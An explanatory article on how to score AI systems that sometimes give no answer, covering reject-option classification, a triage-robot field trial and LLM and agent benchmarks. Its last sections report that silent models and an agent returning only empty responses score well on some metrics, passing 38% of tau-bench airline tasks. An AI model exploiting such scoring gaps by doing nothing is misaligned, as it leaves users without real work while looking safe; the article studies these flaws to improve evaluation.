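# Scoring AI systems that may give no answer: completed assessments, correct assessments and safety

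## Three measures for a system that may leave cases unanswered

Automated assessment systems take in a case, such as a photograph, a set of sensor readings or an exam question, and return a label or an answer. Many of them sometimes return nothing. A program that screens medical images may leave an unclear scan to a doctor, a language model may reply that it does not know, and a robot sent to examine injured people may never find one of them. Whoever scores such a system has to decide how to count the unanswered cases. Three measures are in common use: the share of cases the system answered, the share of its answers that were right, and the share of all cases it got right. The choice of measure can change which of two systems ranks higher.

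Triage is the sorting of patients by how urgently they need treatment. It matters most when casualties outnumber the people able to treat them. After the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, for example, responders faced around 250 casualties within minutes, according to Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025) in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*.

The same team worked on robots and drones that examine casualties from a distance and report nine findings on each, including severe bleeding, head wounds and whether the eyes are open. In a field trial, the robots' own detectors unintentionally left 69% of those findings blank. Sensors cut out for moments at a time. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026), a later paper on the same trial, describes fog, dust, and casualties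 partly hidden under debris or inside vehicles. The robots failed to locate one of the casualties.

A system can also leave a case blank deliberately because its answer is likely to be wrong, and a person then usually takes over. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons for doing this. The case may be ambiguous, either because the evidence fits more than one label or because the model is too simple for the pattern it has to capture. More training data does not necessarily help in either situation. Or the case may be novel, meaning that it is unlike anything in the training data and the model would have to extrapolate. The survey includes broken sensors as one source of novel cases, so a deliberate blank can also result from a breakdown. For example, a failing camera may produce a picture so strange that the system declines to judge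 it, whereas a dead camera produces no picture at all.

"No output" covers all of these blanks, whatever the reason. "Abstention" is the narrower word, for a blank that the system itself chose.

### The count table

A case is one assessment the system was supposed to make. In the robot trial, a case was one finding on one casualty, so 20 casualties with nine findings each made 180 cases. Someone then compares each output with a reference judgement, such as the injury the organisers had assigned to the volunteer or mannequin. Every case falls into exactly one of three groups.

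| Result | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Correct output | C |
| Wrong output | W |
| No output | N |
| All cases | T = C + W + N |

Four rates follow from these counts.

| Rate | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | (C + W) / T | share of all cases with an output |
| Accuracy among attempts | C / (C + W) | share of outputs that are correct |
| Overall correct rate | C / T | share of all cases with a correct output |
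| Wrong-output rate | W / T | share of all cases with a wrong output |

The wrong-output rate is published less often than the other three, although it counts the outputs that could mislead somebody. Only accuracy among attempts divides by the number of outputs, so its denominator changes with the system's behaviour. If there are no outputs, the formula becomes zero divided by zero and has no value. Some researchers assign a value by convention. For example, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) set it to zero in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*

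Two identities tie the rates together. Multiply the attempt rate by the accuracy among attempts, and the number of outputs cancels:

(C + W) / T × C / (C + W) = C / T

So the overall correct rate equals the attempt rate times the accuracy among attempts. Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević (2015), in *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection*, use the same identity, written with the rejected share r, so that the attempt rate is 1 − r. The other identity comes from dividing C + W + N = T by T:

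C / T + W / T + N / T = 1

The correct, wrong and unanswered shares sum to one. It follows that the wrong-output rate is the attempt rate minus the overall correct rate.

The shares of correct, wrong and unanswered cases add up to 100%, so the attempt rate and the accuracy among attempts are enough to calculate all three. Almost any other pair of measures also works, but some pairs fail when a system makes no mistakes or only mistakes. For example, an accuracy among attempts of 100% and a wrong-output rate of zero are equivalent, so together they don't determine the attempt rate. Condessa and colleagues point to this case, in which two systems can both be right every time they answer, while one of them also discards answers that would have been correct.

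No single rate determines the others, except at extremes such as an overall correct rate of 100%. Suppose system A has to report whether each of 100 casualties is bleeding severely. It answers for 60 of them, getting 48 right and 12 wrong, and gives no answer for the other 40. Its attempt rate is 60%, its accuracy among attempts is 80% (48 of 60), its overall correct rate is 48% and its wrong-output rate is 12%. Each of the other systems in this table shares exactly one of those four rates with A.

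| System | Correct | Wrong | No output | Attempt rate | Accuracy among attempts | Overall correct rate | Wrong-output rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 48 | 12 | 40 | 60% | 80% | 48% | 12% |
| B | 6 | 54 | 40 | **60%** | 10% | 6% | 54% |
| C | 4 | 1 | 95 | 5% | **80%** | 4% | 1% |
| D | 48 | 52 | 0 | 100% | 48% | **48%** | 52% |
| E | 88 | 12 | 0 | 100% | 88% | 88% | **12%** |

B answers as many cases as A, but its answers are nearly always wrong. C is as accurate as A when it answers, but it answers for only five casualties in a hundred. D gets as many casualties right as A, but it also gives wrong answers for 40 that A left unanswered. E makes the same number of mistakes as A and gets 40 more casualties right. A buyer who saw only the column where A and another system have the same number would think the two equally good.

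Abstentions in the count table can be split further. A system that abstains often has a candidate answer that it withholds, and Condessa and colleagues divide the rejected cases by whether that answer would have been correct. Suppose all 40 of A's blanks were abstentions, and 15 of the withheld answers were right and 25 wrong. If A had been forced to answer everything, it would have scored 63 correct and 37 wrong. By abstaining, it avoided 25 errors but lost 15 correct answers. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer, which the table doesn't show. A blank caused by a dead camera can't be classified this way, because there was no answer to withhold.

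### From cheque readers to selective classification

The formal study of rejecting cases began with machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, published *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*. The practical problem was reading numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques and other business documents. Worn print and electrical noise made some characters ambiguous, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of identifying it. He defined the error rate as one minus the rate of correct recognition minus the rejection rate, which is the second identity above. He then derived the rule that makes the fewest errors for any given rejection rate.

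Chow returned to the subject in 1970 with a simple rule in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*. The system calculates the probability of each possible label given the evidence, and rejects the case if the highest probability is below 1 − t, where t is a threshold that the designer picks. Every accepted case then has a probability of at least 1 − t of being right, so on average no more than a fraction t of the accepted cases are wrong. With t at 0.1, accuracy among attempts should be at least 90%. The bound does not indicate how many cases the system will accept.

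Chow wrote that rejected patterns go to special handling, such as a second scan or inspection by a person. He also warned that tightening the threshold seldom removes one error for each added reject, because some of the newly rejected patterns would have been recognized correctly.

The 1970 paper also shows that, if the probabilities are right, the error rate can be calculated solely from how the rejection rates change as the threshold moves. That would save a lot of labour, because a machine records its own rejections, while someone has to look for its errors. But the probabilities are hard to get right. In a 1972 paper in the same collection, Keinosuke Fukunaga and David Kessell found that this method underestimates the true error when the designer has to estimate the probability model from samples.

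Accounts differ on when research on classifiers with a reject option began. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) goes back to Chow's 1957 paper, while Hendrickx and colleagues start their survey in 1970. The terms most researchers now use came later. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) adopted the term "selective classification" for classification with a reject option. They described a system by its coverage, which is the attempt rate, and its risk, which is the average loss on the cases it accepts.

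They observed that most earlier work had added a reject mechanism to a particular learning method. They wanted to know which combinations of risk and coverage any method could reach. Their results apply to an idealised setting in which at least one of the candidate rules labels every case correctly. With a finite list of candidate rules, a learner can guarantee zero errors and still answer a share of cases that approaches 100% as training examples accumulate. For linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight line or a flat plane, they constructed an unfavourable distribution of cases in which guaranteeing zero errors forces the learner to reject everything.

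*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies the framework to the networks used in current image recognition. The user sets the highest error rate they will accept among answered cases, and the aim is to answer as many cases as possible without exceeding it.

### One name, several quantities

Chow's error rate and El-Yaniv and Wiener's risk have different denominators. Chow divided the number of wrong outputs by the number of all cases, while El-Yaniv and Wiener divide it by the number of accepted cases. System A has an error rate of 12% and a risk of 20%. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) uses both measures under different names. "Selective risk" is the probability that an output is wrong, given that the system accepted the case. "Generalized risk" is the probability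 that the system accepts a case and gets it wrong.

"Accuracy" has the same problem, and Rusiecki and colleagues use it with both denominators in one paper. In their results section, "Accuracy" means correct outputs divided by outputs, and the full system reaches 56%. In the abstract, "overall triage accuracy" means correct outputs divided by all cases, which gives 53%. The results section calls this second measure "Performance". The abstract also reports "accuracy of physiological assessment", which matches neither ratio. Those percentages fit the points that the robots earned under the competition's scoring scheme, divided by the points available.

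"Reliability" is the word most likely to mislead an outsider. Rusiecki and colleagues use it for the attempt rate, which is the number of completed measurements divided by the number of possible ones. Engineers usually mean that equipment keeps working for a stated time without breaking down. In psychological testing, it means that repeated measurements of the same thing agree. A robot whose software is stuck on "no severe bleeding" would miss every casualty who is bleeding severely. It would still be perfectly reliable by all three definitions, because it answers every case, never breaks down and gives the same result on every repetition.

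| Name | Used by | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Rusiecki and colleagues | attempt rate |
| Coverage | El-Yaniv and Wiener | attempt rate |
| Acceptance rate | Chow | attempt rate |
| Accuracy | Rusiecki and colleagues | accuracy among attempts |
| Nonrejected accuracy | Condessa and colleagues | accuracy among attempts |
| Selective accuracy | Rabanser and Papernot | accuracy among attempts |
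| Selective risk | Traub and colleagues | one minus accuracy among attempts, if every error counts the same |
| Performance; overall triage accuracy | Rusiecki and colleagues | overall correct rate |
| Error rate | Chow | wrong-output rate |
| Generalized risk | Traub and colleagues | wrong-output rate, if every error counts the same |

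## How the three measures diverged in a field trial of a triage robot

The robots in the casualty trial belonged to Team Chiron, which included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh. The team was competing in the DARPA Triage Challenge, a three-year contest run by the US military's research agency, in which robots and drones assess simulated casualties. Eleven teams took part in the first round, in Perry, Georgia, in September and October 2024 (DARPA, 2024), and Chiron came fourth. The results are two years old, and the contest has since grown. Its final had 54 simulated casualties (Violante, 2026, *DARPA Triage Challenge, vince RoboScout con droni e robot Spot*).

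Rusiecki and colleagues analyse two courses, an open battlefield with 11 casualties and a convoy ambush with nine. They leave out a third, where hardware failed. The team used three four-legged ground robots and two drones, and had up to thirty minutes on each course. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2024) allowed people to steer the machines by remote control, but not to see the casualty reports or submit any by hand, so "autonomous" describes the assessment and not necessarily the steering.

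The rules define each finding by what a sensor could detect from a distance. Severe bleeding, for example, means visible active bleeding, or blood over more than half of the body. A body region is "normal" if it shows no sign of a wound.

A separate AI model, or detector, handled each finding. Different groups built the detectors, and the rest of the system received only their labels, without any measure of confidence. When a detector produced no output, its field stayed blank. This set of detectors is the "robot alone" in the comparison that follows.

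### How the network fills a blank

The team's addition was a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities for each variable. Here the variables are the findings, and an arrow runs from a cause to its effect, such as from an amputated leg to severe bleeding. The variables with arrows pointing to X are called the parents of X. The probability of any complete set of findings is then a product with one factor per variable:

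P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Networks like this often learn their tables from data, but no suitable data on mass casualties existed. The team instead interviewed three emergency-medicine experts, each with more than ten years in the field, and turned their statements into probabilities. A strong link, such as "a leg amputation almost always causes severe bleeding", was given a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and a moderate link between 0.4 and 0.6. The experts then reviewed the draft, and the engineers adjusted it by hand.

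One published entry gives a 0.7 probability that a casualty with a head wound has closed eyes. If a detector reports a head wound and there is no other evidence about the eyes, the most probable label is "closed". Even if the head wound is real and the probability is exactly right, that label will be wrong three times in ten.

The network also infers causes from effects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 casualties have head wounds and that 20% of the other 70 have closed eyes. Then 21 casualties have both a head wound and closed eyes (70% of 30), and 14 have closed eyes without a head wound. Of the 35 with closed eyes, 60% have a head wound. If a detector reports closed eyes, "wound" becomes the likelier label for the head, although no detector has reported on the head.

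The network treated each detector label as certain. If a detector mistook a bent leg for an amputation, the network would also assign a high probability to severe bleeding.

### The counts

For the 180 cases, the paper lists correct outputs and attempts by finding, and subtraction gives the wrong outputs and the blanks.

| Finding | Possible labels | Robot alone: correct | Wrong | Blank | With network: correct | Wrong | Blank |
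|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding | 2 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Respiratory distress | 2 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| Head injury | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Torso injury | 2 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Leg injury | 3 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Arm injury | 3 | 3 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Eyes | 3 | 0 | 1 | 19 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Speech | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 12 | 1 |
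| Movement | 4 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| All | | 25 | 30 | 125 | 96 | 75 | 9 |

The last column has one blank in every row because the robots never found one of the 20 casualties, a person in the convoy ambush. The network filled every field for the other 19. It can infer missing findings, but only for casualties the robots have located.

The four rates are calculated from the bottom row. The ranges in brackets are approximate 95% confidence intervals, which show how far each rate could plausibly be from its long-run value with so few cases.

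| Rate | Robot alone | With network |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 31% (24–37%) | 95% (92–98%) |
| Accuracy among attempts | 45% (32–59%) | 56% (49–64%) |
| Overall correct rate | 14% (9–19%) | 53% (46–61%) |
| Wrong-output rate | 17% (11–22%) | 42% (34–49%) |

(The paper gives the robot's accuracy as 46%, but 25 out of 55 rounds to 45%.)

All three published measures improved, but by very different amounts. The overall correct rate, reported in the abstract as "overall triage accuracy", nearly quadrupled, mostly because the system answered more cases. The attempt rate grew by a factor of 3.1 and accuracy by a factor of only 1.2. At the old accuracy of 45%, the 116 extra attempts would have added about 53 correct outputs; the actual gain was 71. A reader could easily misread the abstract's phrase as meaning that the robot's judgements had become four times as good. The word "triage" is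 also misleading, because none of the nine findings is a priority category, so the counts don't show how often the system would have put casualties in the right order of urgency.

The paper does not report the wrong-output rate, the measure that got worse. Wrong outputs rose from 30 to 75. Accuracy among attempts can still improve because it depends only on the ratio of right to wrong outputs, and the number of right outputs grew faster.

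Comparing accuracy finding by finding is harder because the robot on its own never attempted to assess head injuries, torso injuries or movement, so its accuracy on those three is undefined. It assessed the eyes once and got it wrong, for an accuracy of 0%. Its average accuracy is 42% over the six findings it attempted, or 28% if the undefined ones are set to zero, as some researchers do. The network's average is 56%, so its advantage is 14 or 28 percentage points, depending on the convention.

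### How much of the gain could be luck

The attempt rates are far apart, but the confidence intervals for accuracy overlap considerably. If the two sets of outputs were independent samples, the interval for the accuracy difference of about 11 percentage points would run from roughly −4 to +26, so the trial doesn't rule out that the network left accuracy unchanged or made it slightly worse.

These intervals understate the uncertainty because they assume that the 180 cases are independent, which they surely aren't. Dust in front of one casualty can spoil several findings at once, and the network uses the same few labels to fill in everything else about that person. An extreme check is to count each casualty as a single observation, which cuts the sample from 180 to 20. The intervals for the attempt rate are still well apart, at 10–51% and 85–100%, and those for the overall correct rate are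 still separate, but only just. The intervals for the wrong-output rate now overlap, so the rise in errors is less certain than it appears from the raw counts.

The two columns describe the same casualties, and probably the same runs. DARPA's *Systems Competition* results page lists one score per team for each course, so the "robot alone" figures presumably come from rescoring those runs without the network's contributions. If so, the comparison is fair, because both versions had the same dust and the same failed sensors. But a proper test would compare the two versions on each case, which isn't possible from the published tables because they give only totals.

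Neither the number of correct outputs nor the number of wrong outputs fell in any of the nine rows. This suggests that the network kept every label from the detectors and only filled blanks, as a network does when it treats those labels as certain. It could also have corrected some labels without changing this pattern, if new errors cancelled out the corrections. Rusiecki and colleagues attribute the gain partly to the network resolving conflicting cues, but the totals show no sign of this, and filling blanks is enough to explain them.

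On this reading, the network added 116 labels, 71 right and 45 wrong, for an accuracy of 61% against the detectors' 45%. The inferred labels were apparently more accurate than the observed ones, though a gap of 16 points is at the edge of what sampling error could explain.

### What an inferred label is worth

Oddly, guesses based on the detectors' labels did better than the labels themselves. The detectors were poor, getting severe bleeding right in six of 12 cases, no better than chance. This problem was not unique to Chiron. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (Hughes, Hussing and colleagues, 2025) describes the University of Pennsylvania's entry in the same contest and reports that the best of three methods identified severe bleeding with 50.5% accuracy on the team's own validation images.

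The later Chiron paper includes a baseline that guesses uniformly among the allowed labels, and the network beats it on every finding. Such guessing is right half the time on the four findings with two labels, a third of the time on the three with three, and a quarter of the time on the two with four, for an average of 39%. The robot's 45% accuracy on the cases it attempted is not reliably better than guessing.

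Random guessing does much better on the overall correct rate. Labelling the 19 located casualties at random would give about 66 correct outputs, or 37% of all cases, compared with 14% for the robot alone. Guessing scores higher because it never leaves a field blank. If the team had kept the detectors' labels and filled the 116 blanks at random, about 46 of those would have been right. The network got 71 right, if it did leave the detectors' labels unchanged. The difference of 25 is a better estimate of what the medical rules contributed than the full gain of 71.

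Even 25 may be generous, because uniform guessing is a weak baseline. A stronger one would always give the most common label. If 15 of the 19 located casualties had no head wound, a program that always printed "normal" would match the network's 15 correct answers without using any evidence. On a finding with two labels, the more common one must fit at least 10 of the 19 people, and the network got 11 right on torso injuries. The network did best on respiratory distress, but the rules count a casualty who isn't breathing as having no distress, so "absent" covers both the healthiest and some of the worst cases. The paper does not publish how many casualties had each label, so nobody outside the team can compare the network with the most-common-label baseline.

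There is reason to suspect that many of the network's labels were correct mainly because they were common ones. The detectors supplied about three labels for each located casualty, more than half of them wrong, and the network produced about six more from those. A Bayesian network can combine evidence about a patient but can't create it. Where evidence is missing or weak, the output moves towards whatever the experts considered usual. Such guesses can be sensible, and even right most of the time, but they describe casualties in general and give a medic hardly any information about a particular patient.

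The Pennsylvania team found that its own neural network for estimating heart rate from video did this. The results looked reasonable next to the true values, but closer analysis showed that the network tended to return a plausible average of 72 to 78 beats per minute regardless of the patient's actual heart rate. Its breathing estimates had the same fault. In the first year of the contest, Hughes and colleagues nonetheless reported the network's breathing rate whenever their radar method had no result. A fallback value like that counts the same as a measurement in the attempt rate.

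Chiron's inferred labels also depend on the observed ones, so errors in the observed labels could spread. The later paper warns that small mistakes in one input could cause large ones in the final output, but reports that the team did not observe this in its experiments. The published counts can't confirm that report, because checking it would require tracing each wrong inferred label back to the detector labels behind it.

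### Whether the fuller report is better

For the two most urgent findings, the network's record looks good. On severe bleeding it added six correct labels and one wrong one. On respiratory distress it added 11 correct and two wrong. A responder deciding whom to reach first would probably accept that exchange, given that the alternative was no information at all. The competition points agree. The robot alone earned nothing for ten of the 20 casualties. With the network, the only casualty without points was the one nobody found, and no casualty's score went down. The total rose from 25 to 61 points out of 132 on the battlefield and from 16 to 45 out of 108 in the ambush. (The abstract gives the corresponding percentages in the wrong order.)

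On the alertness findings (eyes, speech and movement), the network added a total of 20 correct labels and 28 wrong ones. This is still better than random guessing, because each finding has three or four possible labels, but a medic who relied on an added label would be misled more often than helped.

If the network had filled only the other six findings and left alertness to the detectors, the system would have finished with 76 correct outputs and 47 wrong ones. Its attempt rate would have been 68%, its accuracy 62% and its overall correct rate 42%. This version has a lower overall correct rate than the one Chiron built, but it makes 28 fewer errors, and many medics might prefer it. Picking the findings after seeing the results makes it look better than it is, and a different selection might work better for another 20 casualties.

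The counts also don't show how many of the seven wrong labels were cases of severe bleeding that the system missed and how many were false alarms, which would only send a medic on a short, unnecessary walk. For a system meant to direct medics to the most urgent patients, this distinction matters more than the difference between 45% and 56%.

I think the strongest argument for caution is that readers of the finished report can't tell inferred labels from observed ones unless the display marks them. The robot alone left about six of nine fields blank for each casualty it located, so anyone could see that it had little information. With the network, all nine fields were filled in, on average five correctly and four incorrectly.

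This is partly fixable because the network calculates a probability for every label it infers. The system could show that probability, or apply Chow's rule and leave a field blank when the probability is too low. Rusiecki and colleagues call for interfaces that pass the uncertainty on to a human operator. The probabilities would need checking first. They come from numbers that engineers set by hand, so a label given a probability of 70% may not be right 70% of the time.

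On the totals alone, the network added 71 correct outputs and 45 wrong ones, so it is a net benefit if one wrong output does less harm than about 1.6 correct outputs do good. That threshold is six for severe bleeding and about 0.7 for the alertness findings.

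## Why a system that says nothing can look safe or useless

Suppose Team Chiron had sent a robot around the two courses with its reporting software switched off, leaving all 180 findings blank. Its overall correct rate would have been 0%, the worst possible, and its wrong-output rate would also have been 0%, the best possible. A common compromise is to subtract the number of wrong outputs from the number of correct ones. By that measure, the silent robot would have scored 0, higher than the real robot without the network, which scored −5 with 25 correct outputs and 30 wrong ones.

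The measures disagree because each puts a different value on a blank. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, point out that any single score over all questions has to give abstention some value. To see this, give each correct output one point, each wrong output no points and each blank v points, then average over all cases:

score = (C + v × N) / T

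If a blank gets no credit (v = 0), it counts the same as an error, and the score is the overall correct rate. If it gets full credit (v = 1), it counts the same as a correct output, and the score is one minus the wrong-output rate. If it gets half credit (v = ½), the score is ½ + (C − W) / (2T), because the number of blanks is N = T − C − W. This score ranks systems in the same order as correct minus wrong.

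Zhang and colleagues compare two imaginary language models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The last column of this table adds a system that never answers.

| | Answers 5% | Answers 80% | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall correct rate | 4.95% | 72% | 0% |
| Wrong-output rate | 0.05% | 8% | 0% |
| Correct minus wrong | 4.9% | 64% | 0% |
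| Accuracy among attempts | 99% | 90% | undefined |

The talkative model scores highest if a blank gets less than about 0.89 of the credit for a correct answer. Between 0.89 and 0.99 the cautious model scores highest, and above 0.99 the silent system does. How much credit a blank should get depends on how much harm a wrong answer does.

None of these scores shows which model is better at choosing when to answer. The talkative model might also reach 99% if it gave only the 5% of its answers it was most confident in, so Zhang and colleagues compare systems at the same attempt rate. They also note that withholding answers at random lowers the wrong-output rate without improving any decision. If the talkative model withheld a random half of its answers, its wrong-output rate would fall from 8% to 4%, but its accuracy among attempts would stay at about 90%.

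Developers also use these values to train models. TruthRL, a training method that Zhang and colleagues test, rewards a model with +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Zhang and colleagues report that models trained to abstain tend to have attempt rates in a narrow, conservative range. Retraining with a different reward for abstention barely changed how often the TruthRL models answered.

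Evaluators can publish two scores instead of choosing a single value for a missing answer. Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, declines some questions, which an older model can answer instead. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI published one set of results that included the older model's answers and another that counted every refusal as a failure.

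### When there are no answers to average

Accuracy among attempts leaves out blanks, so it is undefined for a system that never answers. Rabanser and Papernot set it to zero in that case. In *CHASE*, Jhawar, Geng and colleagues (2026) describe a system that watches videos of vesicles, tiny fluid-filled bubbles of membrane, and judges whether two of them are connected. They define its error rate as zero if it accepts no cases, which gives a silent system the best possible score instead of the worst.

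The choice of error rate for a system that gives no answers hardly matters for the main results in *CHASE*, because the team set its thresholds to answer about 80% or 90% of cases. It would matter to a hospital that averaged error rates over many small groups of patients. If groups with no answers were scored as zero, they would lower the average, and the system would look safest in the groups where it answered nothing. Reporting "undefined" for those groups, together with the number of answers, avoids this.

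A few answers are almost as uninformative as none. A system that answers only five questions, all correctly, has an accuracy of 100%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to 48%.

Jhawar and colleagues also use a score in which the value of an abstention varies from case to case. Their simulator records whether each video contains enough evidence to decide. If it does, only the correct label earns credit; otherwise only abstaining does, and even a correct label counts as a mistake. This fits the purpose of abstaining better than a fixed value, but it requires someone to know which cases are unanswerable, which is often impossible outside a simulator. A system that never answered would still score 100% on the hardest subset of their videos, where the evidence is always insufficient.

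### Silence on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe its original set of 6,000 difficult questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The instructions tell each model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second model then grades each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). Three measures follow:

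- Omniscience Index, or net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)
- Accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- Hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

Artificial Analysis calls the overall correct rate "accuracy". Its net score is correct minus wrong, on a scale from −100 to 100. Its hallucination rate divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, so it matches none of the rates in the count table. Zhang and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for wrong answers divided by all questions.

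When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, had a net score of 4.8. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. They consider this a minor problem in practice, because the model that attempted the fewest questions still attempted 42% of them. They suggest that a smaller penalty for wrong answers could reduce the problem.

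The silent model would have done even better on the hallucination rate, with a perfect 0%. The rate would have been undefined for a model that answered everything correctly, because the formula would have divided zero by zero.

In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, at 1%. The next model's rate was 12%. MiniCPM5-1B is a very small model from the Chinese lab OpenBMB, with one billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Artificial Analysis' *OpenBMB has released MiniCPM5-1B (Non-reasoning), the leading 1B open-weights model* (2026) explains that it declined the vast majority of questions and had a net score of −1.

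The model with the lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard had a hallucination rate of 1% and a net score of −1. This means that it answered about 1% of the questions wrongly and even fewer correctly, so its accuracy was between zero and about 1%. When it did answer, it was wrong more often than right.

A user on OpenBMB's *MiniCPM5-1B* page interpreted the result as a breakthrough in truthfulness and called the model almost ideal for retrieving knowledge. The developers replied that a small model can achieve such a rate by often refusing to answer, and that people should consider that rate together with the answer rate and accuracy.

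The next table compares it with other models. For most models, the share of wrong answers is the accuracy minus the net score. For Gemma 3 270M, the share comes from the counts, which the published rates are precise enough to recover. For MiniCPM5-1B, it is estimated from the hallucination rate.

| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
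| Silent system | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| MiniCPM5-1B | 0–1% | about 1% | 1% | −1 |
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.9% | 32% | 32% | −31 |
| MiniCPM5-2B | 8% | 20% | 22% | −12 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 16% | 69% | 82% | −53 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 |

(Claude Fable 5.2 took a newer version of the test with different questions, so its scores are not directly comparable with the others.)

MiniCPM5-1B and Gemma 3 270M had similarly little knowledge, and the hallucination rate is useful for comparing them because it shows that one usually abstained while the other often guessed. Artificial Analysis calls abstaining "the more honest posture", which is fair as a comparison between those two. But the rate is misleading about MiniCPM5-2B, a larger model from the same lab as MiniCPM5-1B. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that MiniCPM5-2B attempted 29% of the questions and got 8% of the total right, at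 least eight times as many as MiniCPM5-1B, yet had a worse hallucination rate and net score. A system that never answered would have had a better net score than every model in the table except Claude Fable 5.2.

### Why the best scorer has a poor hallucination rate

In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The difference between the two is the share of all questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. The model failed to give a correct answer on 21% of questions, so its hallucination rate was about 12/21, or 57%. Because the published scores are rounded, the true rate could be from 51% to 63%.

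Although this hallucination rate is above 50%, only about 13% of the model's answers were false, leaving partial answers aside. The rate is high because its denominator contains only the questions the model didn't get right, and a model that knows a lot has few of these. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions right and 10 wrong, and leaves 70 blank. Its hallucination rate is 10/80, or 12.5%. If it then learns the answers to 60 of the questions it had left blank, it becomes more useful and still makes only 10 errors, but its rate rises to 10/20, or 50%.

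The same thing can happen between successive models. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than its predecessor on AA-Omniscience, while its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. Part of that rise came from Opus 5 answering more often when it was uncertain.

A model with a low hallucination rate can still know a lot. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest rate in December, 4%, and one of them, Argon, is among the most capable models available. No model outside the Fable 5.2 family had a net score above 64, so Argon's accuracy was at most about 66%. That is at least 12 percentage points below Fable 5.2's accuracy, but Argon answered at most about 4% of all questions wrongly, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. Which model is better depends on the use.

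Artificial Analysis also uses these results in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate 5%. A model that never answers would get five of those 15 points, the same number as a model that answers everything and gets half of it right.

### Truthful but uninformative

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an older benchmark, dealt with this problem by grading truthfulness and informativeness separately. It had 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. An answer counted as truthful if it asserted nothing false, so "no comment" was truthful but not informative.

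The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions but both truthful and informative on only 21%. The other 37% of its answers were true but uninformative. A human participant was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%. A program that always printed "no comment" would have been truthful on every question, beating the human, but informative on none.

Truthfulness here is one minus the wrong-output rate, and the combined score is close to the overall correct rate. Reporting both shows when a model scores as truthful because it gives little information. This mattered for the 2021 results, in which the larger models were less truthful than the smaller ones but more informative.

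### Agents that pass by doing nothing

AI agents carry out tasks, such as changing a flight booking, instead of only answering questions. Many benchmarks grade them by checking the state of a simulated system afterwards. When the correct outcome is no change, an agent that does nothing passes.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent can pass some tasks in τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, without saying anything. In some tasks, the customer asks for something that company policy forbids, so a good agent refuses and leaves the database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses also left the database unchanged, and it passed 38% of the airline tasks.

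The designers had good reason to reward inaction, since refusing a forbidden request is the correct response. But the check could not distinguish an agent that had read the policy and refused from one that had done nothing, so a blank output on those tasks earned the same score as a correct one.

Some later benchmarks avoid rewarding an agent for doing nothing. Artificial Analysis' version of AutomationBench, which tests office tasks across several business applications, divides its checks into objectives and guardrails. An objective is something the agent has to make true, such as that a particular message has been sent. A guardrail is already true at the start, and the agent must keep it true. The score for a task is the percentage of objectives completed, or zero if the agent breaks any guardrail. An idle agent would therefore score zero even though it broke no guardrails. τ²-Bench Telecom,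 a successor to τ-bench, gives agents faults to repair, such as a phone without mobile data, and an idle agent leaves the fault in place.

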